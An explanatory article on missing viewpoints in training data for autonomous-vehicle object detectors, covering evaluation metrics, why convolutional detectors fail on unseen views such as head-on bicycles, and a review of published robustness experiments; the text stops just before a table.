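# Missing viewpoints in training data for object detection in autonomous vehicles

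## What is a coverage gap in training data?

An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, relies largely on an object detector to identify what is on the road around it. An object detector is a model that takes camera images or lidar points (distance measurements from a scanning laser) and returns boxes, each with a class such as "bicycle" and a confidence score. It learns what a bicycle looks like from labelled pictures, which show each object from some directions more than from others. If almost every bicycle in the training set is seen from the side, the detector may fail to recognise one coming straight towards the car. A coverage gap is a view that occurs in use but is absent, or nearly absent, from the training set.

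### How developers train and score a detector

Annotators first draw a rectangle around every object of the chosen classes in every training image and label its class. The detector then predicts boxes for an image, a loss function measures how much they differ from the annotators' boxes, and the training program adjusts the detector's weights slightly to reduce that difference. The program goes through the training set many times. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes one-stage detectors as predicting classes and coordinates at every position in the image. Two-stage detectors first pick out regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its edges.

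In both designs, the loss adds up errors only on the training images. If none of those images shows a dog from the front, no step of training corrects the detector for missing one. Whether the detector does miss front-facing dogs depends on how much carries over from the views it has seen, which has to be tested by experiment. *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2014) trained detectors with the front or side views removed. *Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) found that image classifiers did much worse on objects rendered from arbitrary directions.

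To score a detector, developers run it on labelled images that they kept out of training. Many of the usual rules go back to PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising objects in ordinary photographs that began in 2005. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, set them out. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeds 0.5:

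IoU = area of overlap / area of the two boxes combined

If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box of the same size that sits 20 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.67 and counts as a detection. At 34 pixels, the IoU is 0.49 and the object counts as missed. The organisers deliberately set a low threshold because even the true box is partly a matter of opinion, for example around a person with outstretched arms. A second box on the same object counts as a false detection.

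Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. The two pull against each other. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lets in more false ones. Average precision (AP) puts the whole trade-off into one figure per class. In the 2007 contest it was the mean of the precision at eleven levels of recall:

AP = (1/11) × [p(0) + p(0.1) + … + p(1)]

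where p(r) is the best precision that the detector reaches at a recall of r or higher. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP.

Everingham and colleagues point out that the AP formula penalises a method that finds only a subset of the objects, such as "side views of cars". Suppose 60% of the cars in a test set are side views, and a detector finds all of those but no other cars, with no false alarms. It has full precision at seven of the eleven recall levels and zero at the other four, so its AP is 0.64. AP can therefore expose a coverage gap if the test set contains many examples of the missing view.

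### Viewpoint, pose and configuration

Viewpoint is the direction from which the sensor sees an object, and it is mostly described by two angles. Azimuth is the horizontal angle. The object faces the sensor at 0°, is side-on at 90° and shows its rear at 180°. Elevation is the vertical angle, which changes when a camera looks down on a dog from the roof of a van. *Beyond PASCAL*, by Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese, measured both angles and distance by fitting 3D models to VOC photographs. It covered twelve classes of rigid objects, such as bicycles and buses, and excluded dogs because their bodies bend.

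Pose here means how an object's parts are arranged, which changes when a dog lies down or jumps. Many papers, including Xiang and colleagues', also use "pose" for the orientation of the whole object. Configuration is how objects combine. A person riding a bicycle and a person pushing one are different configurations of the same two classes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while she was pushing a bicycle. Computer vision researchers had already seen that such combinations might need separate attention. One entrant in the 2007 VOC contest trained separate detectors for a person on a horse, on a bicycle and on a motorbike.

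Whether missing viewpoints amount to a coverage gap depends on how the detector will be used. Xiang and colleagues found very few photographs of sofas from behind, because most sofas stand against a wall. That shortage is harmless for a detector used only on sofas in living rooms. A shortage of front views of bicycles or dogs would be a gap for a vehicle's detector, because bicycles approach cars head-on and dogs turn to face them.

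### The dog and the bicycle

Two imaginary training sets make the idea concrete. In one, no dog faces the camera. In the other, every bicycle appears in profile. How imaginary are they? The VOC annotators tagged objects as seen from the front, rear, left or right, or left the view unspecified, and Malisiewicz (2006), in *Image and Bounding Box Means for PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2006*, gives the number of objects under each tag in that year's training and validation images. Three classes are worth setting side by side:

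| Class | Front | Rear | Left or right | Unspecified | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 11 | 6 | 169 | 137 | 323 |
| Dog | 44 | 6 | 67 | 305 | 422 |
| Bus | 16 | 13 | 27 | 179 | 235 |

The bicycle example is close to what VOC contains. Of the 186 bicycles with a named view, 169 (91%) are in profile and 11 are head-on. VOC does not support the dog example, since 44 of the 117 dogs with a named view face the camera. The dataset has only six rear views of dogs and one among 429 cats.

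The large "unspecified" column makes these counts harder to interpret. CAM2, an image-analysis project, has a labelling guide that mostly copies the VOC guidelines of 2007. Under it, annotators go by the body rather than the head, allow a tolerance of 10 to 20 degrees, and leave ambiguous cases unspecified. Even at 20 degrees either way, the four named views cover only 160 of the 360 degrees. If the 2006 annotators worked to a similar tolerance, they would have labelled about 22% of randomly angled bicycles as profile views and at least 56% as unspecified. The actual shares are 52% and 42%, so the dataset does lean towards profile views. But many of the 137 unspecified bicycles are probably three-quarter views, which show some of the front wheel and handlebars, so the gap around the head-on view may be milder than it appears from the figure of 11.

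The source of the images also affects which viewpoints are missing. Some of the 2006 images came from a Microsoft Research collection whose photographers, according to Everingham and colleagues, set out to capture particular classes, with the object large, well lit and central. People who want a picture of a bicycle usually take it from the side. Malisiewicz suspected a similar bias with cars because he thought their fronts were harder to photograph than their sides. Images from a camera on a moving car have different biases, so the VOC counts are evidence that ordinary image collection can produce such gaps, but they don't indicate which gaps driving datasets have.

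### Faults that resemble a coverage gap

Class imbalance means that a dataset holds far more of one class than of another. For example, the 2007 VOC training and validation images contain 4,690 people and 215 dining tables. Class imbalance is separate from coverage. There are fewer buses than bicycles in the example above, yet the buses with a named view are spread almost evenly over front, rear, left and right. Adding a thousand more bicycles in profile would raise the class count without filling the gap in viewpoints. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of how to justify trust in machine-learning components, makes a similar distinction between balance, which concerns how features are distributed inside the dataset, and completeness, which compares the dataset with the domain in which the system will operate. A coverage gap is a failure of completeness, so establishing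 one requires some knowledge from outside the dataset of what appears on the road.

Missing and wrong labels harm a detector differently from missing views. Sophos, in *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists*, reported that the computer vision firm Roboflow had checked 15,000 images by hand in a driving dataset from the online school Udacity and found problems in 4,986. Dozens of cyclists had no label, and 217 images had no labels at all although they showed cars, pedestrians or lights. Udacity answered that the dataset was an old teaching aid and that its car had not driven on public streets for years. An unlabelled cyclist counts as background, so training penalises the detector for finding it. A missing view gives the detector nothing to learn from, and an annotator who can fix a label cannot label a view that nobody photographed. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues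 study labelling faults specifically in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*.

A detector may also meet objects from a class it was never trained on. In CODA, a collection of 1,500 road scenes with unusual objects, Li and colleagues separate new classes, such as dogs and strollers, from odd instances of familiar classes, such as an unusual cyclist. More than 90% of the objects belong to new classes. A conventional detector misses these by design because it can only output classes on its list. It should detect the unusual cyclist but often does not. Coverage gaps concern familiar classes, so the dog example assumes a detector with a dog class. That assumption is generous, because Li and colleagues count dogs among the classes that common driving benchmarks leave out.

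A coverage gap can cause a detector to miss an object even in clear daylight, because the training set lacks examples of the object from that view. Darkness, rain and fog cause misses by removing information from the image. A detector trained on thousands of front-facing dogs can still miss one at night because the camera recorded little more than a smudge. The two problems often occur together, because a training set can lack a view only under certain conditions, such as at night.

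### Each attribute covered, the combination absent

Suppose a team collects 1,000 labelled bicycles. The front views all come from daytime drives and the side views all from night drives.

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front view | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Side view | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A dataset can cover two attributes separately and still have a gap where they combine. For example, half of its bicycles could be shown from the front and half of its images could be taken at night, yet it could contain no bicycle seen from the front at night, which is how an oncoming bicycle appears to a driver on an unlit road.

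Totals for individual attributes may not reveal whether a combination of them is missing from the data. If a share *a* of the objects has one property and a share *b* has another, the share with both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. With 70% front views and 60% night images, at least 30% must be front views at night. If both shares are 50%, there may be none. Published figures often cover only one attribute at a time. Li and colleagues, for example, report the weather in CODA (75% clear, 22% cloudy, 4% rainy) separately from the share of night scenes (9%). That makes about 60 rainy scenes and 135 night scenes, but anywhere from none to about 60 could be both.

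The unit to count is the cell, which is one combination of attribute values, such as a bicycle seen from the front at night, 40 to 60 metres away. The number of cells grows quickly as attributes are added. Eight azimuth sectors, three daylight levels, two weather types and four distance bands make 192 cells for a single class. Even if the 323 bicycles in VOC 2006 were spread evenly, they would average fewer than two per cell.

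### How a test score can hide the failure

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) sorts fourteen concerns about neural networks in driving into four groups: the open world, the data, the network, and its evaluation. Under this grouping, a coverage gap begins as a data problem. Whether anyone notices it before the car is on the road depends largely on how the network is evaluated.

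Consider a test set of 10,000 dogs. Side views make up 99% of them, and the detector finds 95% of those; front views make up the other 1%, and it finds 20%. Overall recall is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.9425

or 94.25%. The detector misses four out of five dogs that face it, and the price in the headline figure is three quarters of a percentage point. A new version that found no front-facing dogs at all, but 95.3% of the side views, would score 94.35% and look like an improvement. The eleven-level AP is blunter still. If neither raised a false alarm, this detector and one that found 95% of dogs from every side would both earn full precision at ten levels and nothing at the last, and both would score 0.91.

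Someone who looks for the failure can at least find it. Front views make up 1% of the dogs but 80 of the 575 misses, about 14%. Scoring them as a separate slice (a subset of the test data that shares some property) gives the 20% directly.

That remedy fails when the test set has the same gap as the training set. This can easily happen by accident, because developers commonly collect one set of images and split it. The 2007 VOC images all came from Flickr, and the organisers put 510 dogs in the training and validation part and 489 in the test part, so a view that Flickr users seldom photograph would be scarce in both. If the test set has no front-facing dogs, developers cannot score that group separately or examine the misses, and measured recall rises to 95%.

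## Why does a detector trained on side views miss a front view?

If a detector has been trained only on side views of bicycles, its output for a bicycle coming straight towards the car depends on how similar the front and side views look, and on what the network has learned from other objects.

### The training loss has no term for a missing view

For bicycles, the average loss that training minimises is an integral over azimuth:

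J(θ) = ∫ p(a) ℓ(θ, a) da, from 0° to 360°

Here θ stands for the detector's weights, p(a) for the density of training bicycles at azimuth a, and ℓ(θ, a) for the average loss on bicycles at that angle. If the training set has no bicycles within 20° of head-on, p(a) is zero there, and those angles add nothing to the training loss J, however large ℓ is. Two detectors that agree on every other view therefore have the same training loss, even if one finds all head-on bicycles and the other finds none.

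A rare view is a milder problem than an absent one. If 1% of the bicycles face the camera, and the average loss is 2.0 on those and 0.1 on the rest, the front views contribute 0.020 of the overall average of 0.119, or 17% of the loss. Training therefore still pushes the weights towards reducing those errors.

Real detectors have a more complicated loss, but the argument carries over. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, describe a two-stage detector that lays reference boxes called anchors over the image, nine at each position, in three sizes and three aspect ratios. The loss for its first stage is

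L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls + λ (1/N_reg) Σ p* L_reg

L_cls penalises a wrong score for "object" or "background", and L_reg penalises a badly placed box. N_cls and N_reg are normalising counts, and λ balances the two terms. The label p* is 1 for an anchor that overlaps an annotated object well and 0 for background, so the box term counts only anchors that overlap annotated objects. If no annotated bicycle faces the camera, neither sum contains an example of that view.

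The integral rules out direct correction of errors on front views when the detector trains only on side views. Training still changes the output for front views, because all views share the same weights, but the integral doesn't determine whether that change helps.

### What changes as the bicycle turns

Take a bicycle of length L = 1.8 m and width W = 0.6 m at the handlebars, far enough away to ignore perspective. At azimuth a, its apparent width is about

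w(a) = L|sin a| + W|cos a|

Each wheel keeps its height but narrows to an ellipse with a width-to-height ratio of |sin a|. The last column below gives the IoU between the bicycle's true box and a box with the same centre and height but the proportions of a side view.

| Azimuth | Apparent width | Wheel, width to height | IoU with profile-shaped box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (side) | 1.80 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
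| 45° | 1.70 m | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 20° | 1.18 m | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 10° | 0.90 m | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0° (front) | 0.60 m | 0 (tyre only) | 0.33 |

At 0°, the two boxes overlap by 0.6 m in width and together cover 1.8 m, so their intersection over union is 0.33. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the bicycle counts as missed and the predicted box counts as a false detection, even if the detector has labelled the bicycle correctly.

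By this measure, a profile-shaped box fails only within about 10° of a direct front or rear view. The range is probably somewhat wider in practice, because the formula treats the bicycle as a solid block, and a real one has wide handlebars only near one end. If a detector also misses bicycles at 30°, the shape of the box can't be the main reason.

When an object is seen from the front instead of the side, the image inside its bounding box changes more than the outline of the box. From the side, a bicycle looks like two circles joined by a frame of triangles. From the front, the front wheel hides the rear one, the triangles collapse into a vertical line, and the handlebars, which hardly show from the side, become the widest part. A dog's head and chest similarly hide its long body. A dog can also turn its head towards the camera while its body stays side-on, so a single viewing angle describes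 a dog less well than a bicycle.

### Why convolution handles a shift but not a turn

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If a bicycle moves 50 pixels to the right, the filter responses move with it. *Deep Learning for 2D and 3D Rotatable Data* (2019) states that convolving a shifted image gives the same result as convolving first and shifting afterwards. Ren and colleagues' anchors also have this property, to within the step size of the network's grid. A detector that has learned to find bicycles on the left of the image can therefore find them on the right without separate examples.

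Standard convolution has no matching property for rotation, even for a photograph tilted on the page. Designers can build networks that handle tilting, because a fixed rule determines where each pixel goes. No such rule exists for an object that turns in depth. *Cross-Domain 3D Equivariant Image Embeddings* (Esteves, Sud and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rotation acts on the object, and the camera's projection comes between the object and the pixels. It concludes that a network has to learn to handle such rotations from data and can do so only approximately. A side-view photograph of a bicycle doesn't show the front of the handlebars, so rearranging its pixels can't supply that view. Mirroring the photograph only turns a left-facing bicycle into a right-facing one.

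Networks tolerate small changes of view. According to Peng and colleagues, convolution and pooling (which keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood) make networks tolerant of shifts, changes of scale and slight rotations, but large 3D rotations remain an open question. Wang, Morton and colleagues (2017) make a similar point in *Viewpoint Adaptation for Rigid Object Detection* about older, hand-designed features, which absorb small local changes but not large changes of shape. To detect people from a raised camera, they treated each person as a flat figure and calculated how its features would warp. This approximation gets worse as the camera rises. It would fail completely for a bicycle seen head-on, since a flat bicycle viewed along its own plane has no width.

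### From an unfamiliar image to a missing box

Anchors tie the detector to the box shapes in its training data. Ren and colleagues train a separate box regressor, the part that adjusts an anchor to fit the object, for each size and aspect ratio. An anchor counts as positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 and as background if its IoU is below 0.3 for every object. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that training ignores the anchors in between because their labels would be ambiguous. However, the anchor that best overlaps an object can count as positive even if its IoU is below 0.7.

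These rules limit the size of the corrections the regressor is trained on. It expresses a change of width as log(w/w_a), where w_a is the anchor's width. For an anchor with the right centre and height, an IoU above 0.7 keeps this value between −0.36 and 0.36. Shrinking an anchor shaped for a side view to fit a head-on bicycle requires a value of log(0.6/1.8) = −1.10, about three times that limit. *TEEP-RCNN* (2026), which detects flaws in steel, added an anchor with an aspect ratio of 3.0 to avoid this kind of extrapolation on long scratches.

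Some detectors take their starting box shapes, called anchors, from the training data. *YOLO9000* (2016) groups the training boxes into clusters and uses a typical box from each, so a shape that is rare in the data may get no cluster of its own. *You Only Look Once* (2015) describes an earlier version that predicted boxes without anchors, and reports that it had trouble with unusual aspect ratios and configurations.

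In road scenes, pedestrians probably make up for much of this because they supply many tall, narrow boxes. The first stage of Faster R-CNN only predicts whether an anchor contains an object of any class, so it may well propose a good box around the oncoming bicycle. The missing examples matter more in the second stage, which classifies what is in the box.

A few front views in the training set may not help every box equally. In the standard recipe described in *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016), the second stage labels training boxes as background if their IoU is at least 0.1 but below 0.5. A profile-shaped box around a head-on bicycle has an IoU of 0.33, so it would be labeled background even though it contains the whole bicycle.

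When a detector misses an oncoming bicycle, the background may be part of the cause as well as the angle. A bicycle crossing the road usually appears in front of buildings or parked cars, while an oncoming one usually has the road behind it, so a training set without front views may also lack bicycles against that background. In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019), on a score that combines precision and recall, detectors were nearly perfect on familiar backgrounds but reached only 35–60% on unseen ones.

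The second stage's score for such a bicycle may depend little on the image. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's output often drifts towards a constant as images move further from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without looking at the image, which for a classifier is the share of each class among the training labels. They trace the drift to weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed bias terms determine the output.

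In Faster R-CNN's second stage, training uses three background boxes for every object box. If predictions drift toward a constant there too, that constant would assign 75% probability to background and split the other 25% among the object classes. With twenty classes, each would get 1.25% on average. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues tested classifiers and regression models but no detectors, and they found exceptions to the pattern. A front-facing bicycle is also not unusual enough that its score should fall all the way to the constant.

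A detector can miss a front view even if the object's score doesn't fall close to zero, because detectors discard low-scoring boxes to reduce false alarms. *TEEP-RCNN*, for example, drops first-stage proposals that score below 0.3. A bicycle that scores 0.25 is therefore discarded just like one that scores 0.01, and the later stages receive no information about it. The detector may also confidently label an oncoming cyclist as a "pedestrian", which keeps a box in place but leads the planning software to misjudge how fast the person will move.

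### The same gap in lidar

Lidar removes part of the problem by measuring distance directly. A bicycle's points keep their true scale at any range, and turning the bicycle rotates them about a vertical axis. But the laser reaches only the surfaces that face it, and a bicycle seen head-on has few of them.

If a scanner's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, neighbouring beams land about 14 cm apart horizontally and 28 cm apart vertically at 40 m. At that distance, a solid block 1.1 m tall would return about 51 points if it were as wide as a bicycle seen from the side (1.8 m), and about 17 if it were as wide as one seen from the front (0.6 m). At 80 m, it would return about 13 and 4 points. A real bicycle returns fewer because many beams pass through the frame and between the spokes.

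Most of the points from a head-on bicycle lie on the front wheel, the handlebars and the rider. The detector must infer how far the bicycle extends behind them, but that length was always visible in the side views it was trained on. If it predicts a box with the right width and height but half the correct length, the 3D IoU is at most 0.5.

With so few points, the front and rear of a bicycle are also hard to tell apart. This mistake doesn't lower the overlap score, because a box turned through 180° covers the same space, but it could be serious on the road. If a cyclist approaches at 5 m/s and the system has the direction reversed, its predicted position is off by 10 m after one second.

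Models that use camera images make a related mistake. *Viewpoints and Keypoints* (Tulsiani and Malik, 2014) reports that errors in estimating viewpoint often involve confusing opposite directions, such as a left-facing and a right-facing car. The paper notes that a bicycle's front wheel can look just like its back wheel until one sees the whole bicycle. Even when given the true bounding box, the paper's best network came within 30° of the correct orientation for only 77% of bicycles, compared with 98% of buses.

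### Why a gap need not cause failure

A detector learns to detect bicycles alongside many other classes, usually after pretraining on a large set of ordinary photographs. If those photographs include oncoming bicycles, the network has trained on that view even though the driving data lacks it. Peng and colleagues suggest that the loss they measured after removing one view was small because the underlying network had already trained on both views, in pretraining and in fine-tuning (further training for the detection task). The loss grew when they also removed front views from the fine-tuning data.

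Training on other classes might also help. A network that has seen cars, motorcycles and pedestrians from every side could learn how objects generally look as they turn, and apply this to a bicycle it has seen only in profile. *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests that compares networks with human vision, summarises similar earlier findings. Networks gained some ability to recognise objects from new viewpoints through pretraining on objects shown from many viewpoints, not through their design, and this ability carried over to classes they had not seen. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) found that viewpoint was the hardest of several transformations to carry over in this way.

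In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) ask whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side. They rendered five car models in five ranges of azimuth, making 25 combinations, and withheld some from training. They kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations the images covered. Networks trained on more combinations did better on the withheld ones.

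Their explanation is that some units in the network learn to respond to one car model from any angle. They score each unit's selectivity S, which compares its average response to its preferred model with its response to the others, and its invariance I, which is 1 minus the gap between its strongest and weakest response to that model across viewpoints. The combined score is √(S × I). For example, a unit that averages 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars has S = 0.6. If its response to the Thunderbird stays between 0.7 and 0.9, I is 0.8 and the combined score is 0.69. If, with the same averages, its response is close to 1 from most angles but 0.1 from the side, I falls to about 0.1 and the score to about 0.24. Scores of this kind rose along with accuracy on the withheld combinations. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that varied views of some objects produce units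 that also work for others.

Seeing other objects from a given view may not readily teach a network to recognize an object it has never seen from that view. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on rotated handwritten digits. Nine digits appeared in all eight orientations, while the tenth appeared in every orientation except upright. A simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing view than on new images of the orientations they had seen, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

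Their theory treats a very wide network as a machine that predicts from similarity to its training examples. For two classes whose views alternate around a ring, with labels +1 and −1, the error on one missing view is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The λ values are the strengths of each frequency in the pattern of similarity around the ring. λ_N is the strength of the fastest frequency, which switches from one class to the other at every step, and the angle brackets mean an average over all frequencies. If the error is above 1, the network puts the missing view in the wrong class. The error shrinks when the classes look very different, which raises λ_N, or when the known views are close together, which raises the average in the denominator. Under this theory, a network bridges a gap by relying on neighbouring views of the same object, and doesn't learn a general rule about rotation from the other classes.

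The theory suggests that the head-on view of a bicycle is a bad one to leave out of the training data. Near head-on (0°), the bicycle's apparent width changes by about 3 cm per degree, three times as fast as near side-on (90°), so the closest remaining views resemble the missing one less. This prediction extends a result about flat digits to solid objects, which Perin and Deny did not test.

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) are also sceptical that networks transfer invariances to classes with few examples. Showing the network those examples more often did not close the gap with larger classes, and they point out that repeating an image adds no new orientations.

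### What each account predicts

If networks rely mainly on similar images of the same class, the number of missed bicycles should depend on the width of the gap in viewing angles. A detector might still work well without any training images of bicycles between 0° and 5° but fail badly without any between 0° and 45°. Adding a few bicycles at 10° or 15° should help a lot, while adding thousands in profile should do almost nothing. Front views of motorcycles should make little difference unless they closely resemble front views of bicycles, in which case the detector may label the bicycle a motorcycle.

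If a detector can apply what it learns about viewpoint from one class to another, it should miss fewer bicycles at unfamiliar angles when more of the other classes appear from all sides, even if the bicycle images stay the same. Missing bicycle views would then cause more misses in a dataset where every class appears from only a few angles than in one where only bicycles do.

Pretraining can make these accounts hard to tell apart. A detector that starts from weights trained on ordinary photographs may recognise an oncoming bicycle because it has generalised from other classes, or because some of the photographs showed oncoming bicycles. To find out which, an experimenter would have to remove front views of bicycles from the pretraining images too, but keep front views of everything else.

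## How much accuracy is lost when views are missing?

When Peng and colleagues removed one viewing direction from part of a detector's training, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 2% in one experiment and by 8% in another. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a detector on familiar objects that had been tipped and overturned, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 25%. The results differ this much mainly because of what the networks had already trained on and how unusual the test views were. A detector that had never trained on front views at any stage would probably lose more than 8%. An upright bicycle seen head-on should reduce accuracy far less than an overturned bus.

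### Removing a view from one stage of training

Peng and colleagues used R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN. R-CNN has several parts, which are trained one after another. A separate program proposes regions of the image that may contain an object. AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers and over 60 million weights, turns each region into a list of numbers called features. A simple classifier for each class, such as horses, then uses those features to decide whether the region shows an object of that class. AlexNet is first pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes.

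The team picked 12 VOC classes that look very different from the front and from the side, such as horses, and left out objects like bottles and tables. They sorted the training objects into front and side views, trained the final classifiers on only one of the two, and tested them on photographs that showed both. The mAP fell by less than 2% whichever view they removed, although the classifiers had only about half the data. However, AlexNet had already been trained on both views in ImageNet and during fine-tuning, so the small loss is weak evidence about what happens when a dataset lacks one of them.

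Peng and colleagues then removed the front-view objects from the fine-tuning set. mAP fell by 5 points, or 8%, which implies a starting score of roughly 60%. They considered this drop much smaller than one might expect. But they did not remove front views from AlexNet's ImageNet pretraining, so the experiment does not measure the loss for a network that has never trained on them.

They also trained detectors on rendered images of 3D models and tested them on real photographs. They kept the number of rendered images fixed and varied the number of viewing directions, showing each object within 15 degrees of one of the chosen directions. Adding side views to front views raised mAP, while a third direction added little. An extra view could lower the score for televisions, possibly because the VOC test photographs don't show televisions from that side. Variety of shape also mattered, since halving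 the number of 3D models per class cut mAP from 28.9% to 23.5%, a relative loss of 19%. A dataset with only a few bicycles would therefore still be weak, even if it showed them from every angle.

### The loss on the missing view itself

The 5-point drop is an average over test photographs that show both front and side views. If the detector did as well as before on side views, the whole loss fell on front views. Removing a view took away about half of the training objects. If front views also make up half of the test objects, the loss on them would be around 10 points. It would be around 20 points if they make up a quarter of the test objects, and 50 if they make up a tenth. These figures are rough because average precision is not a simple average over objects.

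The calculation matters most for bicycles. In the 2006 VOC counts, front and rear views made up only 17 of the 186 bicycles with a named view. A detector that found every profile bicycle and none of those 17, with no false alarms, would still have an average precision of 0.91. Peng and colleagues scored their detectors on the full test set, so their mAP figures are consistent with complete failure on the missing view for a class in which that view is rare.

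### Missing combinations without pretraining

Madan and colleagues avoided the complication of pretraining by training every network from scratch. They used 3,400 training images of the rendered cars. They also trained networks on 70,000 photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The photographs showed six classes, such as buses and tanks, from six horizontal directions. Again, some combinations of class and direction were missing from the training images.

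Training on more combinations improves accuracy on the missing ones even when the added angles are further from the missing angles. Madan and colleagues tested this by starting with the closest angles and then adding more and more distant ones. Resemblance to neighbouring views therefore can't fully explain how a network recognises an object from an angle at which it has never seen that object.

Because the number of images was fixed, including more combinations left fewer images of each, and accuracy on the familiar combinations fell somewhat. A developer who tested only on those would therefore have preferred the dataset with more missing combinations.

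The design of the network also made a large difference. Networks that used the same layers to name the object and estimate its viewing angle did much worse on missing combinations than pairs of separate networks, even when the pair had only an eighth as many neurons. On familiar combinations, the shared design did as well or slightly better. Faster R-CNN also uses shared layers for two tasks, naming an object and placing its box. Madan and colleagues tested no detectors, so whether sharing layers makes Faster R-CNN worse at unfamiliar views is an open question.

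These results can't be converted into a number of missed bicycles. The main score combines accuracy at naming the object with accuracy at estimating its angle, and the two did not always rise together. Accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. With 1,700 training photographs of everyday objects, accuracy on combinations of object and angle missing from training improved as the training data became more varied, but stayed low.

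### Unfamiliar orientations in real photographs

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on photographs of ten rigid classes, including bicycles, buses and motorbikes. They used the viewing angles that Xiang and colleagues had measured in the PASCAL3D+ image collection to split it so that training and test objects shared no orientations, then added photographs from the internet to the test set. Other test sets changed the object's shape, its texture, the background or the weather. Each test photograph was meant to be unfamiliar in only one of these respects, and three annotators removed training images that were too similar to the test images.

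The two detectors were Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, a one-stage design. Unfamiliar backgrounds and shapes reduced accuracy the most for both, more than a new orientation did. An oncoming bicycle often has an unfamiliar background too, so a detector may lose more accuracy on the road than it would from the change of orientation alone.

Image classifiers had a different weakness. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, lost 16 percentage points of accuracy in unfamiliar weather but only 6.5 against unfamiliar backgrounds. If a change of background reduces a detector's accuracy this much more than a classifier's, then a classifier's loss from a new orientation is a poor estimate of a detector's loss.

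Zhao and colleagues also found no significant difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind many newer vision models. Stronger image augmentation, which blends or restyles the training photographs, did not help with new shapes or orientations. Some of their results suggest that networks with an explicit 3D representation of the object are more robust.

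Pretraining complicates this benchmark too. PASCAL3D+ takes many of its photographs from ImageNet, and the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet. Their pretraining may therefore have included the "unfamiliar" orientations, and possibly some of the same photographs. As in Peng and colleagues' experiment, only the later training excluded these orientations.

The original benchmark averaged 52 images for each combination of class and type of change. If a detector finds 60% of 52 bicycles, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss for bicycles alone. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the benchmark. Its classification test has 1,426 objects in unfamiliar orientations, including 207 bicycles. A sample of 207 would narrow the margin to about 7 points.

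### Familiar objects turned at random

Alcorn and colleagues took networks that others had already trained and searched for orientations in which those networks failed. They did not remove anything from the training data. From about 100 3D models, they chose the 30 that looked most realistic and that the classifier Inception-v3 recognised well. All 30 showed things a car might meet in traffic, including school buses, motor scooters and a German shepherd.

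Inception-v3 classified 83% of the images correctly when the objects were upright, turned in steps of 30 degrees, and shown at three distances. When all three rotation angles were chosen at random from the full circle, and position and distance also varied, it was correct in only 3.09% of the images for the median object.

The drop from 83% to 3% says little about an oncoming bicycle. Pitch is a forward or backward tilt, and roll is a sideways one. With both angles drawn from the full circle, an object has both within 15 degrees of upright in only about 1.4% of cases:

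2 × (30/360)² = 0.014

The factor of 2 accounts for objects that pitch by 180 degrees and roll by 180 degrees, which end up upright again but facing the other way. Nearly all the random images therefore show objects tipped over, on their side or upside down. Distance also contributed, since most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. Inception-v3 did well on the upright test, which covered all horizontal directions and is much closer to what a car sees.

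The network may have failed because its training photographs probably contained few tilted objects. Xiao, Du and Marlet (2021) note in *PoseContrast* that 95% of the images in PASCAL3D+ show objects rotated by at most 15 degrees within the picture. But Alcorn and colleagues offer a second explanation, that networks may be fragile even near orientations they know. They took images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 10 degrees about the vertical axis, 8 degrees of pitch or 9 degrees of roll. However, these starting images came from the random search and many may have been borderline cases, so an upright object might tolerate larger rotations.

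### The same orientations shown to a detector

Alcorn and colleagues also ran YOLOv3, a one-stage detector trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. They kept the 13 objects whose classes appear in both ImageNet and COCO and that YOLOv3 labelled correctly in more than 70% of the upright views. The table gives the percentage of images with the correct label for five of these objects.

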